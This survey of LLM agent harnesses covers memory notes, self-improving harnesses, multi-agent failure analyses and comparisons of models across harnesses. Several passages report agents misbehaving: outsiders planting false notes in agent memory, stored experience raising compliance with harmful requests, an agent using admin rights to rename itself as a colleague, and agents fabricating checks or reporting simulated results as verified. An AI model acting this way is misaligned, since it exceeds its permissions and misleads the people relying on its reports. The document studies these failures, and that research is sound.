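Ouyang and colleagues also tracked how successive notes changed one strategy for finding information about a particular user. The first note was to look for navigation links. Later notes added checking identifiers, then using search filters, and finally comparing the results with what the task required. The researchers chose this single example, but it shows notes getting more useful with experience. ReasoningBank only adds notes, so the early, cruder versions stay in storage.

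### Mistakes that memory repeats

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that when the harness retrieves a record of a similar past task, the agent tends to produce a similar result, so an error in the old result can spread to the new task. The paper recommends deleting records that agents rarely retrieve or that have led to poor results.

A lesson that recurs across runs can still be wrong. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a note that an IBM system derived independently from several runs on AppWorld. For lists that an app returns one page at a time, the advice was to request pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app's default was 5. When the first page came back with 5 items, the agent concluded that it had reached the end and missed the rest. As a result,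 it failed a task that it had solved without the note.

The researchers rewrote the note by hand, with instructions to set the page limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty, which works whatever the default is. Their system counted how many runs supported each note, but it could not detect that a note was wrong or out of date. The count is a kind of vote among runs of the same model, so correlated errors weaken it as they would any vote. *CONTRAMEM* (2026) describes a related problem, "blind-spot inheritance", in which notes drawn from one model's attempts reproduce the gaps that made those attempts fail.

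Google found a more stubborn case when Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon. In the game's remakes, the player has to bring a thirsty guard an item called TEA. The original has no such item, but the model became fixated on it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, says this was far from the only such fixation. The worst ones involved what Google calls "context poisoning", in which false information about the game got into several parts of the model's input, such as its goals and its summary of events. This could take a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the model pursued impossible or irrelevant goals.

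Repetition probably made these beliefs hard to correct. In each new call, the model read the false claim in more than one place, stated as fact, and based its next summary on it. The vending machine agent that recovered from a similar breakdown did so by rereading an email it hadn't written.

### Lessons, logs or no memory at all

Whether notes help an agent depends partly on the model. Jayaram and colleagues had several models write their own notes from AppWorld's training tasks, then tested the models on 168 new tasks.

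| Model | Success without notes | Success with all notes | Number of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 207 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 191 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% | 87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% | 199 |

The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with fewer notes. It reached 55.4% with about 29 selected notes per task, though the team chose that setting by comparing results on the test itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 9.5 points from the full set of 191 notes but only 2.9 from a summary of 12 rules. Of the 191 notes, 144 came from a single run each, and a summary would naturally omit those as unimportant. For the stronger models, the notes mostly turned near misses into successes. On the hardest tasks, gpt-oss-120b still failed about two times out of three even with its best selection.

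Small differences in these results mean little. When the team ran DeepSeek twice with identical settings, about 32 of the 168 tasks switched between success and failure, though the total solved barely changed. They therefore treat gaps of fewer than five tasks as noise. This matters because the evidence that notes make an agent more consistent is thin. On a set of 40 customer service tasks, notes raised the share that GPT-4.1 solved in all three trials from 27.5% to 32.5%, a difference of two tasks.

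Jayaram and colleagues also reran ACE on DeepSeek-V3.2. Their own system scored 89.3% and ACE scored 80.4%, but most of that gap came from the harnesses. Without notes, their harness scored 79.8% and ACE's version scored 72.0%. Notes added 9.5 points to their system and 8.4 to ACE, so the two memories were about equally good. ACE used about 2.4 times as many tokens per task.

Memory can make an agent fail tasks it could solve without it, and an average score can hide these failures. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A model acting as judge attributed 52% of them to a note that the agent had followed. The most common problem was that the note was wrong. Under one rule for a simulated household, for example, a task involving a lamp was finished once the object was next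 to the lit lamp. The transcript the rule was based on contradicted it, but the agent never saw that transcript.

The paper's system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full transcript. The agent starts with all the lessons and can open the transcript when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failed run. The table gives average scores over eight test sets, all with the same model and harness.

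| Memory | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5 |
| ExpeL (an edited list of rules) | 80.3 |
| AWM | 81.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 |
| WikiTrace's lessons without the links | 87.0 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 |

ReasoningBank scored slightly lower than the agent without memory on four of the eight sets. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 4.5% of the time with WikiTrace and 9.7% of the time when run again without memory, so WikiTrace seemed to make the agent steadier. The links helped most when the agent was stuck and looked for a specific fact in an old run, such as the exact form of a command. However, WikiTrace puts every lesson into the first input, so it would need a way to select lessons once the collection outgrew the context window.

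The links may help because models don't use lessons very faithfully. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of agents running on 13 models to see whether their behavior changed. The agents consistently depended on raw transcripts but often ignored or misread condensed lessons, even when those lessons were the only experience available.

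A lesson is most likely to work better than a log when the same mistake keeps recurring, the model is nearly good enough to avoid it, and the harness keeps the original record. A log is safer than a summary that a model has rewritten many times. Memory adds little when the model already succeeds almost every time or can't apply the advice. Gains in other kinds of work have also been modest. On workplace tasks in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), stored procedures added 2.8 points on average, and a round of refinement added another 5.2. For coding agents, *REM* (2026) concludes that reused experience rarely compounds in practice, because its value depends on what the agent is doing when it receives that experience.

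### Planted notes and changing goals

An agent that reads web pages, emails or customer messages may also save a false statement that an outsider planted there. A later call, perhaps weeks afterward, then receives the statement as one of the agent's own notes, with no sign of where it came from.

Zhang and colleagues measured something similar by having a deliberately harmful Reflector write notes while ACE was learning FiNER. When one update in five was harmful, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1%, still well above the 70.7% without a playbook. When every update was harmful, it fell to 66.7%. That is reassuring about scattered bad notes, but an attacker could do harm without lowering average accuracy, for example with a single false note about where to send a supplier's payments. A record of each note's source would at least let a later check spot it.

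Even genuine experience can make an agent less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that received harmful requests among their ordinary tasks. As the agents stored records of carrying out those requests, harmful requests succeeded more often. Storing records of refusals made the agents safer but could make them less useful.

Seth Herd, who had argued in 2023 that agents with readable notes would be easier to oversee, raised a more general worry in an April 2025 post, *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. Herd argues that companies have a strong reason to build agents that learn on the job, since people who can't form new memories are rarely employable for office work. Herd expects such agents to accumulate new beliefs and behaviors, which may change their effective alignment, meaning how well their aims match what people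 intend. Developers may test the model thoroughly before release, but the agent's behavior also depends on notes it writes later.

For example, a shop agent might save the lesson that ignoring refund requests improves the monthly balance. From then on it would treat customers differently, even though its weights hadn't changed and nobody had given it a new goal. The safety experiments support part of Herd's argument, since stored experience did change how agents responded to harmful requests, but they don't show that an agent would develop lasting goals of its own.

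### An agent that rewrites the harness

ACE changes the notes but not the procedure for writing and using them. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets a model improve that procedure. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) allows changes to the harness code itself, including how it builds prompts, what it stores and when it makes another call.

The search starts with a few existing harnesses. Ordinary code runs each one on a set of tasks and saves its source code, its scores and the full logs in a folder. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, then looks through the folder, works out why earlier versions failed and writes new ones. The same ordinary code tests those and adds their logs to the folder, and the cycle repeats. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. The model inside the harness stays the same throughout.

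In one search, the coding agent's first two attempts fixed plausible bugs and also changed the prompt. Both did worse than the starting point. In the third round, the agent noticed that both attempts included the same prompt change, which had told the model to clean up after itself and led it to delete files it still needed. Several more attempts to repair the control flow also failed. In the seventh round, the agent left the prompt and control flow unchanged and added a single command that runs before the first model call and lists the installed programming languages, the available files and the free memory. That version was the best of the search. The command saves the model the two to four turns it would otherwise spend finding out what is on the machine.

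The coding agent produced much better harnesses when it could read full logs. On a text classification problem, the median harness scored 50.0% when the agent had the logs, 34.6% when it saw only code and scores, and 34.9% when it also got summaries written by a model, which had again left out important information.

### New data, new models and a familiar test

Meta-Harness first searched for a classification harness using three data sets, with gpt-oss-120b as the classifier. On separate test questions, the chosen harness averaged 48.6% to ACE's 40.9%, and added less than a quarter as much context. About 70% of that lead came from one data set, which asks for the criminal charge that fits a case description. The harness lists all the possible labels, shows a relevant past example of each, and sets similar examples with different labels side by side.

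The same harness averaged 73.1% on nine data sets that weren't used in the search, compared with 70.2% for ACE and 67.0% for the model with no examples. The advantage is smaller than on the original three data sets, but it shows that the harness hadn't merely adapted to them.

The team ran a second search, using gpt-oss-20b, for a better way to retrieve solved examples for olympiad-level mathematics. They then tested the winning harness on 200 new problems with that model and four others. Accuracy rose for all five, by 4.7 points on average. The paper describes all five models as held out, but only four were new, and those four gained about 5 points on average. Most of the improvement came from retrieval itself, since a standard method that fetches the five most similar problems gained 4.0 points on average, although it made two of the models slightly worse.

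These gains don't all come from a model's own experience. Opus 4.6 is much stronger than the models in the classification and mathematics tests, and it may have put some of its own knowledge into the harnesses it wrote. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a single model both to solve tasks and to edit the harness, so it needs no outside model. It matched Meta-Harness on text classification with a small model, but that model's weights were no longer fixed.

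The third test, TerminalBench-2, is harder to interpret because the team used the same tasks for the search and for the final score. It has 89 long tasks on a computer's command line. With Opus 4.6, the new harness passed 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness it was based on. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it passed 37.6%, 2.1 points more than the next-best agent. The team argues that a separate test set would have left too few tasks for the search, and that other developers also tune their harnesses on this benchmark.

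Picking the best of many candidates on one test favors lucky ones. Suppose ten harnesses are equally good, and each has a 75% chance of passing each of the 89 tasks. Their scores will typically differ from 75% by four or five points through luck alone, and the best of the ten will score about 82% on average. The effect is smaller in practice, because many tasks are nearly certain successes or failures, but a lead of 1.7 points is also small. Running the winner again would remove the luck. But neither a rerun nor the team's own check, which searched the code for text copied from particular tasks, would show whether the harness had adapted to those 89 tasks.

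## Why teams of agents fail

An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat, and it used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

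*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run to show how a few mistakes can combine into a failure that no single step explains. The run used only one agent, and a second might have noticed the problem. Many harnesses therefore divide a job among a team. An orchestrator gives each subagent one part of the job and its own context window, and the agents can check each other's work. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in November 2026 to find out why such teams still fail.

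### Tracing a failure to its origin

For each run, an annotator read the full record and looked for the origin, the earliest mistake that led to the final failure. The annotator then noted where agents reused the mistake, whether anything in the record contradicted it, whether anyone flagged a problem, and what happened next. Last, the annotator recorded the symptom, the step where a wrong result became the final answer or the run ended without an answer. In the Alex Turner run, the origin was the decision to rename the account, and the symptom was the long wait. Between the two, the agent proceeded as if it had asked Turner, though evidence of the error appeared twice in the record.

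Claude annotated the runs, using a separate instance for each and a written protocol of about four pages. It rated its confidence as high for fewer than half of the runs, and nobody has measured how often people would agree with it. Existing human labels allow a partial check on 88 of the runs. They mark the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The step Claude marked as the origin of the failure was within one step of the human label in 59% of those runs. It was earlier in 37 runs, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on, and later in 11, mostly where the agents had repaired the labeled mistake and failed because of another one.

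These 88 runs come from only two systems, both answering research questions. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs specialists in web browsing, files and code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a group of agents with expert roles. The median origin came 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from origin to symptom was 67% of the run, so agents typically spent most of a run building on a mistake.

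In 42% of the 95 runs, the failure began with a wrong decision by an agent that had the information to make the right one. Another 26% began with a fabrication. For example, an agent might claim a check it had never made, or give a tool a made-up file path and accept the tool's report of success. Only 11 runs first went wrong in the messages and handoffs between agents. In ten of those, CaptainAgent's manager had passed its group a garbled or substituted task, so the agents never saw the real question.

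Most of these teams therefore failed because of mistakes that a single agent could also make. Typically, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, which acted on it.

### Warnings that changed nothing

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistake before the final failure. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

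An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. A response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the error. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that the team was stuck in a loop. It then changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

These figures don't show that agents never recover, because all 95 runs failed. A run in which an agent found and fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded and so not been in the sample. Contrary evidence is also easier to spot when the reader knows the run failed. Wang and colleagues would need to annotate successful runs in the same way to learn how often a warning leads to a repair.

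They also searched the text of all 58 Magentic-One runs in the original collection, a check that doesn't depend on Claude's judgment, and found that 26 had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web browser, in 21 of those 25 cases. A developer relying on their labels would have tried to improve the wrong part of the system.

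Claude also assessed which safeguards could have caught each mistake. By its assessment, an independent judge that reads the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, and a fixed statement of the task's goals and limits could have caught 67%. Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards, so the figures are upper estimates. A judge running on the same model as the agents might overlook the same evidence.

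### Why a retry can pay twice

A common way to recover from an error is to restore a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state saved before the error. Wang and colleagues estimate that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping was faulty, and the restored agent would start again with the same fault. In the other four, the error had already spread to information that several agents shared.

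The estimate may be somewhat pessimistic, because models vary from run to run and a second attempt might produce a better plan. But it also assumes that the harness restores the state from just before the error occurred. A harness that detects a problem only near the end can't determine how far back to go, and its most recent checkpoint probably contains the error.

Restoring the agent's state also doesn't undo what the agent did in the outside world. The Alex Turner agent would lose its memory of renaming the account, but the account would keep its new name. Payments are riskier. Suppose an agent pays a $200 invoice and the bank's confirmation gets lost. The harness times out, restores the state from before the payment and has the agent try again, so the invoice is paid twice.

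Conventional software prevents this with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so that the server can recognize the repeat and ignore it. This is harder with an agent because the model writes the repeated request from scratch. If the second version describes the invoice slightly differently, a key calculated from the text will not match, and the bank will treat the request as a new payment. The harness can avoid this by assigning a key to the intended payment and storing it outside the agent's state. It can also check the bank's records before retrying.

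Wang and colleagues cite two 2026 benchmarks that measured the problem. On UndoBench, a simple retry after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. On LIMBO, leading models duplicated a write that was still pending, or that the system had delivered twice, in 56–74% of cases. In one comparison, adding a key to every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The 95 failed runs can't add to this evidence because in 92 of them no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system.

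### Fourteen kinds of failure

In an earlier and larger project, Cemri, Pan and colleagues had sorted failures by their symptoms (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025). They developed a taxonomy called MAST, with 14 kinds of failure in three groups, from 150 runs that experts had read closely. They then used a language model to apply it to more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks.

| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
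|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's stated reasoning | 32.3% |
| Verification | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly | 23.5% |

Human annotators agreed well on the labels, but Wang and colleagues point out that the agreement score comes from three people and only 15 runs. Harness developers can fix some of the failures. In one test, a change to the workflow of ChatDev, a team of agents that simulates a software company, raised its success by 9.4%.

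A MAST label describes a failure but doesn't identify its cause. When Wang and colleagues applied the labels to their own runs, 44 involved a verifier that approved something wrong. Sixteen of these started with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, and six with a corrupted handoff, where the verifier checked an answer to the wrong question. A developer who knows only that the verifier failed can't tell whether it should have looked up a source, inspected a file or reread the user's request.

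The kinds of failure also depend on how a team works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep private information. Some MAST failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise among these agents, but new ones do, such as never discovering that another agent has the needed capability.

### What a team gains on research questions

Developers accept these risks because a team can search in several directions at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the agents behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan in external memory, because it could lose the plan once its context window passes 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, typically three to five, that search in parallel and report back. The lead agent combines their findings and decides whether to start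 more subagents. At the end, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher on Anthropic's internal research test than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

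The team also used far more computing. Anthropic estimates that an ordinary agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from more searches, and Anthropic doesn't report how a single agent would do with the same number of tokens. A single agent might not use that many tokens as well, though, because its one context window would fill up.

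Early versions had trouble dividing the work. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others did the same research on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent's prompt now tells it to give every subagent a goal, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits.

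Anthropic considers teams a poor fit for work in which agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other's results. In 2025 it said this included most coding. Carlini's 16 compiler agents ran into this problem when they all tried to fix the same bug in the Linux build.

### The same budget, divided up

Google researchers Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. All used the same tools, the same prompts and about the same total number of reasoning tokens, so the teams had no extra computing. The original study tested 180 configurations, which combined nine models, five arrangements and four benchmarks (Kim and Liu, 2026, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*). A later version added two benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations.

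In an independent team, the agents work in parallel and the harness joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work, checks the results and combines them. In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the task until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the subagents talk to each other.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralized team |
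|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing code) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative, so the centralized teams' 81% gain on Finance-Agent is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralized teams also did well there and had small gains on BrowseComp-Plus (9%) and Workbench (6%). Across all the benchmarks, the four kinds of team did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

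Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. PlanCraft tasks are harder to divide because they are short chains of steps that depend on each other. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team split the recipe lookup, inventory check and crafting among three agents, though the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used up tokens that the agents needed for the task.

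Kim and colleagues suggest that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Most of the table fits this, but decentralized teams improved results on Workbench, where the single agent was already above that level. The statistical term behind the threshold also loses significance under a stricter test that accounts for there being only six benchmarks, so the threshold is a rough guide at best. The two added benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences on them mean little.

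Larger teams have more to coordinate. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from teams of up to four agents that six agents would need about 69 turns per task and ten about 157, compared with seven for a single agent. With a fixed budget, each agent in a growing team soon has little left for its own part of the task. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams.

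### How errors spread in each arrangement

Kim and Liu write that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times, because an orchestrator catches mistakes before they reach the final result. The full study shows that this claim needs careful reading.

| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Error factor | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
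| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | n/a |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

The error factor is an estimate of how much extra work coordination problems caused, based on the text of the runs. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63% versus 53%), so an error factor of 17 doesn't mean they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the error factor no longer predicted success on its own.

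An orchestrator seems to prevent some mistakes. Agents left out facts they had already established in 15.8–25.2% of cases when working alone, 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralized teams. Hybrid teams' complicated communication led to far more misunderstandings and conflicts over who should do what.

But an orchestrator is also a single point of failure. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with about 29,000 runs in which researchers corrupted messages between agents. Teams without a hierarchy still succeeded 53% of the time. Chains and hierarchies succeeded only about 3% of the time, because the correct information had no other route to the agent that needed it.

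Discussion between agents can also lead to errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticized each other's forecasts and persuaded a minority to abandon its correct view. In another case, agents working in sequence produced a confident forecast because the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

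### What a summary leaves out

Even if no agent makes a mistake, a subagent's report usually contains less than the subagent found. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models this loss. Suppose that a task requires *N* findings, such as facts from different web pages, and that an agent given *b* items passes on each of them with probability

chance that an item survives = *C* / *b*^*δ*

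*C* is the chance that an item survives when it is the only one, and *δ* measures how quickly that chance falls as items compete for attention. He estimates *C* at 0.571 and *δ* at about 0.34.

A single agent has to deal with all *N* findings at once, so it keeps

*N* × *C* / *N*^*δ* = *C* × *N*^(1−*δ*)

In a system with two tiers, √*N* subagents each handle √*N* findings and report to an orchestrator. Each finding now has to survive two summaries. Each summary is less crowded, but (√*N*^*δ*)² is again *N*^*δ*, so the crowding does just as much damage in total. The second summary also costs another factor of *C*. In addition, the orchestrator's instructions may be misunderstood, and He puts the chance that a subagent works on the right thing, *μ*, at 0.939. The two tiers therefore keep

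*C*² × *μ* × *N*^(1−*δ*)

That is *C* × *μ*, or about 54%, of what the single agent keeps.

In return, the top agent reads less and so has fewer chances to absorb an error. This matters because its context lasts for the whole task, while a subagent's context disappears when the subagent finishes. If each item is wrong with probability *ε*, the chance that everything the top agent reads is right is (1 − *ε*)^*N* for a single agent and (1 − *ε*)^√*N* with two tiers. For 100 findings and an error rate of 2%, the model gives these results:

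| | One agent | Two tiers | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings kept | 11.9 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Items the top agent reads | 100 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Chance that all of them are right | 13% | 82% | 91% |

He multiplies the findings kept by the chance of an error-free context to find the best number of tiers. That number is two here, and it rises very slowly with the size of the task, to three for ten thousand findings and four for a million.

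### Testing the 54% estimate

The estimate depends heavily on *C*, which He measured on web searches rather than on reports from subagents. In 550 cases where a research agent's search returned a single result, the agent's next turn mentioned that result 57.1% of the time. Some of the unmentioned results were probably irrelevant, so ignoring them lost nothing, but He acknowledges that they still count against *C*. A subagent might be much more likely to pass on something it has already judged important. If *C* were 0.9, two tiers would keep 85% of what one agent keeps.

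Crowding does equal damage in both systems only if one formula holds for short and long inputs alike, and He's data don't quite fit it. For searches that returned ten results, the formula predicts that each result has a 26% chance of surviving. The measured figure was 35%, and it was about the same for batches of 40. Most of the loss came later, as the context filled up. Using 35% instead of 26% at both summaries, the two tiers in the example would keep 11.8 findings, almost the same as the single agent's 11.9. If subagents with short inputs could summarize almost without loss, a team would keep more than a single agent, as He's general theory allows.

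The figure for *μ* comes from the MAST collection. The estimate assumes that each instruction has the same chance of going wrong, and derives that chance from how the share of runs with misaligned agents grew with the number of handoffs. Nearly all of the evidence comes from one system, Magentic-One. The estimate may be too pessimistic because teams in trouble send more messages. The model also treats a misunderstood instruction as a total loss, when the subagent may still return something useful.

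The protection against errors is probably weaker than the table suggests. The model gives a subagent's whole report the same 2% chance of being wrong as a single finding, but the ten reports in the example contain about 26 findings. If each finding has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right drops from 82% to 59%. In Wang and colleagues' runs, errors often passed from one agent to the next, and many began in the plan, where an extra tier gives no protection. However, one wrong fact doesn't always ruin a task, so a single agent's risk of failure is lower than its 13% chance of an error-free context implies.

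A harness can also avoid much of the loss that He describes. In Anthropic's system, subagents can save their full results as files and send the lead agent only a reference, which is meant to prevent what Anthropic calls a "game of telephone." The details then remain available even if a subagent's report omits them, but the lead agent has to open the file when it needs them.

The 54% figure also depends on the team and the single agent starting with the same findings. A team can usually gather more, and under He's formula it breaks even when it collects about 2.6 times as many. Anthropic's research teams used nearly four times as many tokens as its ordinary agents, so their large gain is compatible with a heavy loss at each handoff.

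Teams also cost less on big jobs, because a single agent has to reread its growing context at every turn. He estimates that two tiers deliver more for the same money once a single agent's job reaches about 403 findings. Most jobs are smaller than that. In 7,244 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, the median session took in a few dozen tool results, and only 7.8% of sessions used a subagent at all. Agents that delegated tended to do so early, and became slightly less likely to delegate as their context filled up.

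## The same model in different harnesses

Google's researchers could compare teams with single agents fairly because they ran the same models in both. The same method works for any harness. When one model attempts the same tasks in two harnesses, any difference that luck can't explain comes from the software around the model. This is the most direct test of how much that software can do. Anthropic's shop, by contrast, got a better model and a better harness at about the same time, so nobody can say which of them stopped the losses.

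A crossed experiment runs every combination of several models and several harnesses, so it also shows whether a harness suits all the models or only some. Neither design shows which part of a harness made the difference, because harnesses usually differ in their prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules at once.

### Claude Code ahead by 36 points, or by none

Two groups tried Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, and came to opposite conclusions.

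The first was the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in shared harnesses so that their scores are comparable. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The agent has to install the code's dependencies, run the code and answer questions about the output. In the team's shared harness, CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, who later ran the compiler project, then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the team checked and got 78%. After the team corrected the grading of eight tasks and dropped a ninth that nobody could reproduce anymore, the score rose to 95%.

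In February 2026, METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. It had already measured the model in ReAct, a simple harness that adds little to the basic agent loop. When METR resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. METR also compared OpenAI's harness, Codex, with its own more elaborate Triframe. In Triframe, one subagent gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals before the harness carries out the best one. With GPT-5, Codex did better than Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

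A third result falls in between. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% in Claude Code and 45.9% in a standardized harness on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark.

### Different tasks, weak baselines and broken connections

The type of task probably explains some of this. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it progresses, while METR's agents work alone. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 offered to do more "if you want," although there was no user to answer. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the last step, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

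But the task can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Code's advantage also varied between models on CORE-Bench itself. These are the scores before the grading was corrected:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |

The team was unsure why, but one of its guesses is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped less capable models and held back Opus 4.5. When the team created the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%. CORE-Agent dates from that time and may be outdated, in which case its weakness explains much of the 36-point gap.

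The same caution applies to the leaderboard's other large gaps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness for software engineering, and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two harnesses. These figures show how much a poorly suited harness can lower a score, not how much a good harness can improve on an adequate one.

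METR put more work into making its comparison fair. It read transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own harnesses, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. It also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget to 32 million, which barely changed the result. METR still calls its versions of the two harnesses unpolished and thinks better prompting could improve them moderately.

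Other faults are harder to spot than a stray space. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the records of 22 model-harness pairings, each tested on three benchmarks. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move the text in an image to the left using the image editor GIMP. Its script never told GIMP to quit, so the program waited for input indefinitely. Pi, a minimal harness, sets no default time limit on commands, so the call never returned and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no image. When the model made the same mistake in another harness, openJiuwen, it received a timeout message after 300 seconds. It then identified the missing quit command, found that the image was already on the disk, checked it and passed the task. The run took 11 minutes.

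Commands that never returned blocked 34 Pi runs in all. The OpenHands harness ends a run when the model keeps repeating a failing action. This stopped 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept sending an edit command without its required content. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. Whether such a setting does harm depends on the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi, and got its best scores on two of three benchmarks in Pi.

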